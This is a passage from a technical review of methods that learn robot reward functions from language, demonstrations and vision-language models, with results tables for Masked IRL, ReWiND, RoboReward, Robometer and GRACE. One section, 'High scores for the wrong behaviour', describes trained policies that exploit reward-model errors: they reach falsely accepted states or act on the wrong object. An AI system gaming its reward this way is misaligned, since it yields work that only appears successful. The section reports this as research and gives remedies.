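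To test the model, the researchers paired crowdworkers to play 813 games, which produced 2,568 requests. One player received random preferences over eight flight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. The other had to book the right flights over six rounds, and earned more by doing so without asking for help. The model read the same requests and then had to pick the best of three flights in 1,000 new sets:

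| What the model uses | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| The flight the words refer to | 52.8% |
| The preferences the words describe | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Exact knowledge of three of the eight preferences | 60.2% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent. The method in the first row learns about the reward only from the behaviour a sentence refers to, which is how Lin and colleagues characterise earlier IRL methods, including LC-RL. Most of the improvement comes from also reading the words as a description of the reward. The test games were the 91 with the highest scores, so these players communicated unusually well, and ordinary requests would probably be harder to interpret.

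Descriptions helped most when the model had seen only one or two requests. People kept mentioning their strongest preferences, whereas each choice from a new set of flights revealed something about all eight preferences. The model also had to work out which flight the user meant, and the component that did this was right only 74 per cent of the time. If users also clicked on the flight they described, the click would serve as a demonstration and remove that source of error.

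### Instructions and descriptions

An instruction specifies what the learner should do now, while a description conveys what is valuable. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each is more useful. In their example, a guide advises a tourist picking mushrooms. The nine kinds of mushroom combine three colours and three patterns, and each patch has three of them. An instruction names one kind to pick, and a description gives the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue.

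The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. If the tourist will visit H patches in total, the value of the guide's advice is:

U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

The two terms are the expected reward in the visible patch and the average expected reward in an unknown one. An instruction is ideal for the visible patch, but the mushroom it names appears in only a third of all patches. In the others, a tourist who takes the advice literally must pick at random. A description of one feature helps tell the mushrooms apart in three quarters of patches. In the simulations, instructions gave the highest possible reward when the horizon H was 1, and guides used only descriptions when H was above 2. When H was large enough, one simulated guide described green mushrooms even though this was irrelevant to the visible patch.

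People made similar choices. Ninety-nine participants gave 2,772 pieces of advice, choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions for those visiting more than one.

A listener can use this pattern to judge how far to generalise the guide's advice. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only of the visible patch, and a description suggests that the guide was also considering future ones. A listener that inferred H and the reward together from the participants' advice earned an average of 0.94 in future patches, out of a possible 1.75. A listener that took the advice literally earned 0.79, and listeners that assumed a fixed H earned 0.83 and 0.91. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated guides who cared only about the visible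 patch, and found that a listener that wrongly assumed they were also considering future patches did worse than a literal one.

The distinction between instructions and descriptions depends on what a sentence conveys, not on its grammar. "Stay away from the laptop" is a command, but it works as a description because it still applies when someone rearranges the table. "Take the left-hand path" is an instruction, and it leaves the reward as ambiguous as a demonstration does. The first sentence is therefore more useful to a robot that will carry mugs around many tables. Nobody in the mushroom study had to plan a sequence of actions, though, and the menus removed the problem of working out what people meant.

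### Saying what should change

Some sentences make sense only alongside a demonstration. If a robot has seen someone walk to one side of a table, "go to the opposite side of the wide table" tells it where to go next time. Goyal, Mooney and Niekum (2023), in *Language-guided Task Adaptation for Imitation Learning*, trained a network to take the final state of the demonstration and such a sentence, and predict the new goal. A second network learned a distance d between states from the order of states in demonstrations, since later states should be closer to the goal. The reward for moving from s to s′ is the reduction in distance to the predicted goal g:

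r(s, s′) = d(s, g) − d(s′, g)

The agent then learns the new task by reinforcement learning, without a demonstration of it.

The researchers tested this in two simulated rooms, one for moving furniture and one for navigation. When crowdworkers paraphrased the template sentences, agents completed 68 and 74 per cent as many episodes during training as agents with the true reward. With the original templates, they completed 87 and 94 per cent as many. Mistakes in the predicted goal caused most of the shortfall. Agents that used the predicted reward and human paraphrases, but started from a policy the system had adapted from the demonstrated task, completed more episodes than agents that learned from scratch with the true reward.

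The user needs to supply only one sentence for each new task, but training the system took 15,000 pairs of demonstrations for each room. A planner generated the pairs, each with one demonstration of the original task and one of the changed task. The network also received a list of the objects and their positions.

Sentences can ask for changes to the path as well as the goal. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, taught a robot from comments such as "move farther from the stove". They first trained two encoders, one for trajectories and one for sentences, on pairs of trajectories A and B with a sentence describing how B differs from A. With φ for a trajectory's code and ψ for a sentence's code, the main part of the loss is:

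loss = −log sigmoid(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

This makes the sentence's code point in the direction from A to B. Adding the code for "move farther from the stove" to the code of any trajectory should then give the code of a similar trajectory that passes farther from the stove. The robot can learn from this imagined trajectory without carrying it out.

When a user makes that comment, the method trains the reward to score the imagined trajectory above both the one the robot showed and the ones that other comments would have produced. The user could have asked the robot to speed up but mentioned the stove, so the stove probably matters more. In simulation, this extra inference improved the learned reward.

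The usual alternative is to show the user two trajectories and ask which is better. The answer gives at most one bit of information. Choosing among eight equally likely comments would give three bits, and the user has to watch only one trajectory. Ten people tried both methods with a real robot arm that fetched a spoon while avoiding a pan. They rated the language method 23.9 per cent higher on average across the survey questions, and spent 11.3 per cent less time on each query even though they had to type. However, eight of them found comparisons convenient, and six found the language method convenient.

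Yang and colleagues tested a narrow range of what people might say to a robot. They recorded 321 trajectories to train the encoders for the kitchen, and the training sentences covered just three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. They acknowledge that the model is limited to feedback about objects in its training data.

### Letting a language model pick the features

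Someone still had to decide in advance which features a comment could refer to. Pretrained language models contain much information about what usually matters in a task, and two methods from teams that share members use this information to choose features.

The first, LGA, works with behaviour cloning. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, process each image in three steps:

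1. List the objects in the image in words.
2. Ask GPT-4 whether each type of object and each colour matters for the user's instruction, such as fetching something to drink water out of.
3. Blank out everything that doesn't matter.

The policy receives only the resulting mask, not the instruction. This helps because cloned policies tend to ignore instructions when the scene alone reveals the task. If a tomato and an apple are both on the table, "Bring me an apple" and "Bring me a tomato" produce different masks, so the policy cannot treat the two requests alike.

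Eighteen paid participants also chose features by hand. Using LGA took them much less time than choosing by hand and led to similar success rates, and both approaches beat ordinary cloning with 10 to 50 demonstrations. However, the simulator supplied perfect object outlines. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, most failures occurred because the captioning model described an object badly. The masks only keep or remove objects, so they also cannot express features such as how high to hold a mug.

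The second method, ALGAE, learns a reward. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, start with a short list of features and add to it one at a time:

1. Fit weights to the current features by maximum entropy IRL, and compute the best trajectory for that reward.
2. Show GPT-4o this trajectory and the demonstration, and ask for one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
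3. Have GPT-4o write code to compute the feature, then fit the weights again.
4. Stop when the robot's best trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

The ALGAE experiments used a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup past a laptop and a person, and each experiment left one feature off the list. The table gives the true reward of the learned behaviour after the destination changed, scaled from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best.

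| Missing feature | ALGAE | All features proposed at once | Features and weights both proposed | IRL on the raw state | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

IRL on the raw state, a list of 97 numbers, did no better than picking a trajectory at random, presumably because it had fitted accidental details of the demonstrations that were irrelevant once the destination changed. Asking the language model for features helped even without a comparison between trajectories, but the model tended to produce many irrelevant ones. ALGAE's comparison with the demonstration improved the choice in three of the four cases and made no difference in the fourth, distance from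 the person.

The researchers decided when ALGAE should stop by comparing trajectories using the true features, which it would lack in a home because only the user would know them. Peng and colleagues also note that the method works only when the language model's priors match what the user wants.

### Masked IRL: relevance as part of the training loss

ALGAE fits a new reward for each preference. Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, instead trains one language-conditioned reward for many preferences, as LC-RL does. It also uses each sentence to decide which parts of the state the reward should ignore.

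The state in their mug task is a list of 19 numbers. Three give the position of the robot's gripper, nine its rotation, and seven the positions of the person and the laptop and the height of the table. For each demonstration and sentence, GPT-4o produces a mask m with a 1 for every relevant number and a 0 for the rest. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

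Training then adds a penalty to the usual maximum entropy loss. Write s⁽ʲ⁾ for the state s with random noise between 0 and 1 added to its j-th number. The new loss is:

loss = IRL loss + λ × average over demonstrations of Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾, ℓ) − r(s, ℓ)|

The sum runs over the states in the demonstration and the 19 numbers in each state. The factor (1 − m_j) is zero for relevant numbers, so the penalty applies only when changing an irrelevant number changes the reward. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

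For a reward that is a weighted sum of the state's numbers, the noise changes the reward by an average of half the size of the weight. The penalty therefore shrinks the weights of irrelevant numbers towards zero. The same idea resolves the tie at the mug table. With a total weight of 2, the best-fitting weights were (1, 1), which made the demonstrated path's log probability 0.19 higher than (0, 2) did. If the sentence marks the person as irrelevant and the penalty exceeds 0.19 per unit of weight on the person, the learner chooses (0, 2) over (1, 1).

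The mask marks the laptop as relevant, but the reward network has to learn from the sentence and the demonstrations whether the robot should approach or avoid it. The mask also cannot remove every accidental pattern. If the person always sat in the same corner, the reward could favour that corner through the gripper's position, which the mask has to keep. Varying the objects' positions, as the researchers did, makes this less likely.

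### Why zeroing the irrelevant numbers fails

A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero before passing them to the reward network. This works well with correct masks, but it works badly with masks from the language model and gets worse with more demonstrations. If a mask wrongly removes the laptop's position, the network cannot learn that the robot is avoiding the laptop, however many demonstrations show it. With the penalty, the network still receives the position. If using the position makes the demonstrations much more probable, the improvement in the IRL loss can outweigh the penalty.

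The researchers' measurements only partly support their explanation. For clear instructions about a single feature, the language model's masks kept every relevant number (a recall of 1.00), and 79 per cent of the numbers they kept were relevant. If wrong deletions were the cause, they must therefore have come mainly from instructions that combined several preferences.

In simulation, each preference gave a positive weight, a negative weight or no weight to each of five features: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. This allows 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the one that gives no feature a weight. The researchers drew 40 for training and 30 for testing. After further training on demonstrations of the test preferences, they measured how often the learned reward scored the better of two trajectories higher.

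Masked IRL performed at least as well as LC-RL throughout, and up to 15 per cent better. It needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. The "LC-RL" in this experiment was the same network, given the same sentences but trained without the penalty, so the comparison is a fair test of the penalty. It doesn't show how Masked IRL would compare with the original LC-RL system, which took images as input.

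### Clarifying "stay away"

People often leave out part of an instruction. Someone who has just guided the arm around the laptop might say only "Stay away", and someone pointing out what matters might say only "Table". Masked IRL uses the demonstration to infer the missing part. It gives GPT-5 the incomplete instruction, the demonstrated trajectory and the shortest path between the same endpoints, and prompts it to write a complete instruction that explains the difference between the two paths.

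The shortest path is the one the robot would take if only reaching the goal mattered. Suppose it passes 10 cm from the laptop and 50 cm from the person, while the demonstration passes 40 cm from the laptop and 30 cm from the person. The demonstrator moved farther from the laptop and closer to the person, so "Stay away" must refer to the laptop. The robot needs both the sentence and the detour, because the sentence doesn't name an object and the detour doesn't show which of its two effects was intended. The comparison can fail if the shortest path already avoids the laptop, since the demonstration may then contain no detour.

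On average over five rounds, 76.4 per cent of the clarifications were correct. The test covered only six preferences, each about the distance to one of three objects. When the model offered more than one clarification, only one had to be right, although the model offered just 1.12 on average. Clarifying the instructions also raised the masks' F1 score from 0.67 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for instructions that were clear from the start.

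On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4 per cent higher win rate than LC-RL with the ambiguous ones. That figure combines the benefits of the clarifications and the penalty. It is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers trained the reward models on clarifications from the most accurate of the five rounds.

### The robot test and its limits

In the real-robot test, two experts guided the arm by hand to give 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences, two for each preference in each of 12 arrangements of the objects. For preferences it had not trained on, each reward model chose the trajectory it rated highest from a recorded set, and the researchers measured how far that choice fell short of the true best one. With the language model's masks, Masked IRL's shortfall was 44.8 per cent smaller than LC-RL's, and with correct masks it was 59.4 per cent smaller.

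These demonstrations are a useful check because they contained human imperfections that the simulated ones lacked. But choosing among recordings is easier than planning a new movement, where an optimiser can search for trajectories that the reward wrongly scores highly. Expert demonstrators are also likely to be more consistent than most users. The researchers report that Masked IRL's reward changed less when they added noise to irrelevant parts of the state, but this is close to what the penalty trains it to do.

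A program made the ambiguous instructions by deleting the object or the relation from complete ones, so the missing part was always one of a few known possibilities. The free-form comments that Sumers and colleagues collected in their game were less tidy, and some teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages.

Masked IRL also depends on the language model's common sense about what a sentence implies, which is reasonable for "Stay away from the laptop". But a user who says this may also want the mug kept level and think that too obvious to mention. A mask based on the sentence alone would mark the gripper's rotation as irrelevant, and the penalty would then make the learned reward less sensitive to spills. Enough demonstrations with a level mug could overcome the penalty, but the mask was meant to avoid the need for many demonstrations.

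The method also assumes that the state is a short list of named quantities that includes everything the user might care about. A language model can judge whether "laptop position" matters, but it has no comparable way to judge each of the hundreds of thousands of pixels in a camera image. One solution, used in LGA, is to detect and name the objects first, but the language model then can't consider any object that the detector misses or misnames.

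## Pretrained vision-language models as reward functions (from 2022)

VLMs avoid Masked IRL's difficulty with camera images because they are trained to relate pixels to words directly. A VLM pretrained on captioned images or video can score how well a scene matches a sentence without any demonstrations of the task, whereas LOReL's classifier had to learn what an opening drawer looks like from annotated robot episodes.

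### Comparing an image with a sentence

Most early work used CLIP, a model from 2021 with two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the two lists point in similar directions when the caption fits the image and in different directions when it doesn't. With g for the image encoder, e for the sentence encoder and o(s) for the camera image in state s, the reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

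R(s, ℓ) = e(ℓ) · g(o(s)) / ( |e(ℓ)| |g(o(s))| )

The similarity is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose each list has only three numbers, which stand for "robot", "kneeling" and "busy background". "A humanoid robot kneeling" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). All the lists below have length 1 as vectors, so the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers.

| Image | Code | Similarity to the sentence | With a baseline sentence |
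|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, busy background | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| Nearly upright, plain background | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.80 | 0.804 |

The similarities are equal, so this reward doesn't encourage the robot to kneel. Real codes have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, but irrelevant parts of the picture affect the score in the same way.

The last column uses a correction from Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. The user adds a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the task, such as "a humanoid robot", here (1, 0, 0). Draw a line through the codes of the two sentences. If x is the image's code and x′ is the nearest point to it on that line, the reward becomes:

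R = 1 − ½ | α x′ + (1 − α) x − e(ℓ) |²

Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary similarity. Setting α = 1, as in the table, measures only movement along the line from "robot" to "robot kneeling". That line may miss something that matters, and most intermediate values of α worked better than either extreme.

### Poses, model size and movement

Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP's similarity, without the baseline, to train a simulated humanoid by reinforcement learning. Each task was one sentence. The humanoid learned five of eight poses with a success rate of 100 per cent, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" 64 per cent of the time, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. The researchers suspect that its round feet made standing on one leg impossible, and that CLIP could not tell crossed arms from ordinary standing. (One of them judged the results,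 counting an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it.)

The humanoid always learned to kneel with the largest public CLIP model and never did with three smaller ones. Yet the rewards' agreement with human labels improved smoothly from one model to the next, so it did little to predict the model size at which learning would start to work. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) also found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents, in two other visual environments.

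The image also has to resemble the photographs CLIP was trained on. In the simulator's original colours, the humanoid knelt in 36 per cent of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle raised it to 100 per cent.

Rocamonde and colleagues credit Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) with the first successful use of CLIP to reward robot manipulation from descriptions, though CLIP needed further training on a dataset made for the purpose. Robot tasks usually involve movement, which a single image cannot show. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses S3D, a video model pretrained on short clips of people doing everyday activities. The robot's only reward comes at the end of an episode and is the product of two codes, one for the video of the episode and one for the task, which the user can specify with a sentence or one video. When the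 researchers tried CLIP on the final image instead, it gave no useful signal.

RoboCLIP trained agents from sentences such as "robot pushing red button". Before any training on the true reward, these agents earned more than twice as much of it as GAIL and AIRL agents on three simulated tasks. GAIL and AIRL, both adversarial methods, each had one demonstration, recorded as exact states. That is very little data for them, so the comparison shows the value of pretraining when demonstrations are scarce but gives little evidence about what happens when they are plentiful. RoboCLIP also used the true reward to pick the best version of each policy, which a user with a real robot could not do.

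When a video served as the task description, the robot could also learn incidental movements from it. In one demonstration, the arm twirled its wrist as it opened a hinged cabinet. The trained robot missed the handle but copied the twirl, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The reward measured similarity to the video, and nothing in the video marked the open door as the goal, so the twirl earned credit too. Text could partly change the task a video described. Sontakke and colleagues took the embedding of a button-pushing video, subtracted the embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". This gave a better reward for closing the drawer than a sentence alone.

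### Predicting progress and rewinding success

Models with no robot training did poorly in later tests. *ReWiND* compared several reward models on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that RoboCLIP's experiments had also used. It measured how closely each model's reward rose with time in successful videos of 17 new tasks, and whether the reward ranked failures, near-successes and successes in the right order. On both measures, 1 is a perfect score and 0 means no relationship.

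| Reward model | Rises during successful videos | Ranks complete attempts |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, pretrained on kitchen videos | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| LIV, trained further on the robot's demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| RoboCLIP | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemini, asked to estimate progress from shuffled frames | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.64 | −0.18 |
| ReWiND | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The first column is a slightly unfair test of RoboCLIP, which scores whole episodes, but the second column tests what it was built for. Sontakke and colleagues had found that its scores tracked the true reward best when the description named the right task. Recognising which task a video shows is evidently easier than judging how well the robot performed it.

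Video-Language Critic is trained to score later frames of a demonstration higher than earlier ones, and its scores do rise during successful videos. But it ranks failed attempts above successful ones slightly more often than not. A model that has seen only successes can do well in training by raising its score as the video goes on.

*ReWiND* takes the same kind of data and adds failures by playing part of each success backwards. With R for the predicted progress after t of a video's T frames, the basic loss is:

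loss = Σ ( R(o₁…o_t, ℓ) − t/T )² + Σ R(o′₁…o′_t, ℓ)²

The first sum trains the model to predict that a demonstration is 30 per cent complete after 30 per cent of its frames. The second trains it to predict zero progress throughout a video o′ of a different task. A third term covers rewound videos. For example, a ten-frame video might play to frame 6 and then run backwards for three frames. The model then receives frames 1 to 6 followed by 5, 4 and 3, with targets that rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A model that always raises its prediction gets the last three wrong. Only the first frame has a position marker, because markers on every frame would let the model infer progress from the frame number.

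Without rewinding, the ranking score fell from 0.82 to 0.56. The model is deliberately small, with fixed pretrained image and text encoders and one trained network that combines their outputs over time. In simulation, it learned from five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, along with about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings.

To teach a robot a new task, the researchers first used the reward model to score the existing demonstrations and pretrained a language-conditioned policy on them by offline reinforcement learning. They then gave the policy a new instruction and let it practise while the reward model scored each attempt. After 100,000 steps on eight new simulated tasks, the policy's success rate was 79 per cent (an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results), compared with about 40 per cent when Video-Language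 Critic provided the reward. On a real robot with two arms, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12 to 68 per cent with the researchers' reward model and from 8 to 10 per cent with Video-Language Critic.

A person watched the real robot, reset the scene after each attempt and signalled each success, which earned a bonus. In simulation, a policy that practised with only the success bonus stayed near zero, so most of the improvement came from the progress scores. However, the pretrained policy already behaved reasonably on the eight simulated tasks. In the real-robot experiments, the method did not help a policy that confidently did the wrong task.

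ReWiND requires no demonstration of the new task, but it does require demonstrations of other tasks by the same robot in the same place. When the researchers left these out and trained only on Open X-Embodiment, the ranking score fell to 0.18.

### Reward models for many robots

Two reward models released in 2026 aim to remove that requirement. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, and the team behind *Robometer* both trained VLMs from the Qwen3-VL family on recordings from many robots, but made different choices about what the model should predict:

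| | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 45,072 scored episodes | Over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, and from people |
| Size | 4 or 8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Output | One score from 1 to 5 at the end of an episode | Progress and success at every frame, and which of two videos is better |
| Source of failures | Changed instructions, shortened videos, real robot attempts scored by people | Real failed attempts, rewound videos, videos of other tasks |

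RoboReward creates failure examples mainly by pairing a video with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, a partial success for putting the pepper on a shelf, and a failure for cleaning the pot. Other language models wrote and checked the new instructions. RoboReward also creates partial successes by cutting videos off before the task is complete. Without both additions, the 4-billion-parameter model's average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

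Lee and colleagues measured those errors on RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 episodes with human-checked scores. They compared 22 models available around the end of 2025. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with 0.69. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which was trained for robotics, came 11th with 0.91.

GPT-5 mini had also helped to plan and check the artificial failures in the benchmark, which may make both leading models look better than they are. The 1,000 test episodes from RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts by robot policies, are a cleaner comparison. On these episodes, the larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the same VLM before this training and 0.86 for GPT-5 mini. Training on robot data still reduced the error, but by much less.

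The errors clearly affected performance on a real robot arm. The table shows success rates over 20 trials after reinforcement learning with each reward source.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Robometer learns progress scores from successful demonstrations. It learns from failed attempts by predicting which of two videos better satisfies the sentence describing the task, so nobody has to score the failures. If a robot lifts a marker, drops it and knocks over the pen holder, it is hard to say whether it got 30 or 50 per cent of the way, but easy to say that a successful attempt was better.

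To test the result, the researchers recorded 976 new trajectories at three institutions. They measured how well each model ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Ties add nothing to the score, which puts the RoboReward models at a disadvantage because they can give only five scores. When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer scored 0.55, so its larger dataset accounts for more of its lead than its method does. When trained on its own data to predict progress alone, Robometer scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including real failures in the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

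With *Robometer* as the reward on a real robot, π0's success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 per cent in under 45 minutes of practice; with RoboReward it reached 55 per cent. On a two-stage task, the success rate reached 70 per cent with Robometer but stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. The comparison used the smaller of the two RoboReward models, which scores higher than the larger one on Robometer's test but clearly lower on RoboRewardBench. Robometer's output also determined when each attempt counted as a success, so the person only had to reset the scene.

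The model can also help with imitation learning. The researchers used it to search unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot for clips that matched an instruction, then fine-tuned π0.5 on the clips it found. On two tasks, the average success rate was 4.5 times as high as with clips from the best alternative search method.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Policies can exploit a VLM's mistakes, just as they can exploit those of the earlier success classifiers. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained on a nut-assembly task with rewards only from an off-the-shelf VLM. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task. It had found states that the VLM wrongly accepted as finished. The proposed remedy is to use demonstrations to improve the VLM's prompt, without changing its weights.

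Lee and colleagues examined what such mistakes consist of. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to an attempt in which the gripper slid off the handle and the drawer stayed shut. It gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer, and full marks to one that ended with the toy monkey still hanging above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the first video, it named the objects correctly but reported that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. It seems to have filled in what usually happens when a robot approaches a drawer. CLIP had similar trouble with crossed arms, where the outcome also depended on a small visual detail.

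Reward models sometimes miss important details in an instruction. In the Robometer experiments, RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Models can also be too sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines cases in which rewording an instruction changes the reward for the same recording. However, a model can give consistent scores that are still poor measures of progress. When the ReWiND researchers gave each task four wordings, RoboCLIP's results hardly varied because its scores were unrelated to progress under all of them. ReWiND, which had trained on reworded instructions, varied slightly but averaged a correlation of 0.74.

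Both 2026 models were trained on changed instructions, which should make a model more sensitive to which object is named, but this was not enough. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a policy practising opening a drawer with Robometer as its reward improved its success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also learned to act on the wrong object more often. RoboReward's larger model had the same effect, which also appeared on a physical robot.

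This can happen even when the reward model scores every success above every failure. Suppose a policy opens the right drawer in 10 per cent of attempts, opens the wrong one in 10 per cent and touches nothing in 80 per cent. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If training multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(2 × score) and rescales the total to 100 per cent, the right drawer rises to 33 per cent and the wrong one to 15. Both replace attempts that touched nothing. These numbers are invented, but the paper gives the rule that an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace. More training would eventually favour the right drawer, but only where the policy can already sometimes open it.

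The finding complicates the usual ways of deciding whether a reward model is good enough to use. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 in simulation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it, which supports testing reward models on recorded episodes. But a reward model can be accurate on average and still score one kind of failure too highly. *CriticHack* proposes checking for this without reinforcement learning, by running the untrained policy, scoring its attempts and seeing which failures score higher than others.

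In its repair, a program redraws the video of each attempt with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, and the reward model scores the video again. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, that drawer now appears closed and the attempt earns no credit for it. The repair needed no human labels and removed the increase in wrong-object behaviour in both simulated tasks and on the robot. However, it requires a way to redraw the scene convincingly, and it would also hide the fact that the robot had knocked over a glass the instruction didn't mention.

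### Satisfying a sentence and explaining a demonstration

Like IRL, ReWiND and Robometer produce a reward from demonstrations and language, but they do it by judging how far a video has progressed toward completing the task a sentence describes. Unlike IRL, they don't model the demonstrator's choices, and neither did the earlier success classifiers. Judging progress needs no planner, which is a large part of why Robometer could train on a million trajectories.

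The mug-table example shows this limitation. Given "bring the mug to the person", a progress model should score all four paths about equally, because each one delivers the mug. Training on the demonstrator's detour round the laptop would even teach the model to treat it as normal progress, since each frame's target depends only on its position in the video. A user could try the instruction "stay away from the laptop", but that describes no end state, and it is unclear what 30 per cent progress would mean.

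When the user supplies a video demonstration, RoboCLIP rewards behaviour that resembles it, including incidental movements such as twirls. It cannot determine which parts of the behaviour the demonstrator cared about.

Language models can take on more of IRL's original job by writing the reward as a program. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, gave a language model expert trajectories and random ones, and no description of the environment. Their method then searches for a program that explains the difference:

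1. The language model writes several candidate reward functions in Python.
2. Each candidate gets a fitness score for how well it separates expert states from the others, using AIRL's discriminator.
3. The language model sees the code of a promising candidate and the states it scored badly, and writes a revised version. The best candidates survive to the next round.
4. In some experiments, an agent trains on the best reward, and its behaviour joins the negative examples.

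Eight expert trajectories per task were enough to produce reward programs that perfectly separated expert states from random ones on held-out data, across 20 kinds of BabyAI task. One version used a single program for many tasks and took the language goal as an input, making it a language-conditioned reward that people can read. Agents trained on that program succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the true reward and 31 per cent for GAIL.

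GAIL had 2,000 expert trajectories per task, but its reward model worked from images, while GRACE's programs read the grid as a table of object types and colours. GRACE's easier input therefore explains part of the gap. Its dependence on this kind of input also limits it elsewhere. The researchers consider neural networks better suited to pixels, and on a simulated humanoid with a long list of joint measurements, GRACE's agents did worse than GAIL's with 200 demonstrations.

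A reward program can also classify every recorded state correctly and still be hard for agents to learn from. In a task with two doors to open, the first reward was correct but left agents stuck partway. Sapora and colleagues had the language model rewrite it so that the reward rose steadily along the expert's path, and agents then learned the task. On a task that involved finding a matching door, agents succeeded 35 per cent of the time with GRACE's reward and 79 per cent with the true reward.

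Writing the reward as code doesn't remove reward ambiguity either. In BabyAI the researchers treated only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example, so the programs, like success classifiers, describe goals and ignore the route. Even with whole trajectories, the tie at the mug table would remain, and breaking it would depend on the language model's prediction of what people usually want.

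## How much human annotation is needed, and how far models can supply it

Most of the methods so far needed people to write sentences, and often to match them to parts of a recording, although GRACE needed no written description of its tasks. The symbolic systems needed a programmer to define every predicate, but could then learn from a handful of sentences. Success classifiers and cloned policies needed no predicates, but took thousands of instructions or hindsight descriptions. Methods that learn subtasks also need the starting point of each one, and methods that imitate reasons need a reason for each action. The table includes some machine-written text for comparison.

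| Method | What needed annotating | Amount | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues' parser | Before-and-after pairs of states | 2,211 commands | Crowdworkers |
| Wang and colleagues' parser | Executions in a grid | 1,000 sentences | Six paid annotators |
| LC-RL | Training tasks in simulated houses | 1,004 commands | A grammar |
| Stepputtis and colleagues' policy | Videos of a simulated arm | 200 commands, expanded to 99,864 | Five graduate students, then a program |
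| LangLfP | Short clips of play | 10,000 instructions | Annotators |
| LOReL, real robot | Whole episodes | 6,000 descriptions | Crowdworkers |
| (SL)³ | Subtasks | Descriptions for 2,000 of 21,000 examples | ALFRED's annotators |
| RT-H | Every movement | Phrases for 100,000 demonstrations | A program |
| Embodied chain of thought | Plans, reasons and object positions | 2.5 million steps | Pretrained models and a program |
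| Masked IRL, real robot | Preferences | 1,200 demonstrations made to order | Two experts |

These amounts are hard to compare. LangLfP has captions for under 1 per cent of its windows and (SL)³ has descriptions for 5 to 10 per cent of its examples, but those percentages are of very different totals. The time it takes to write one sentence also varies a great deal.

### Hours, pay and mistakes

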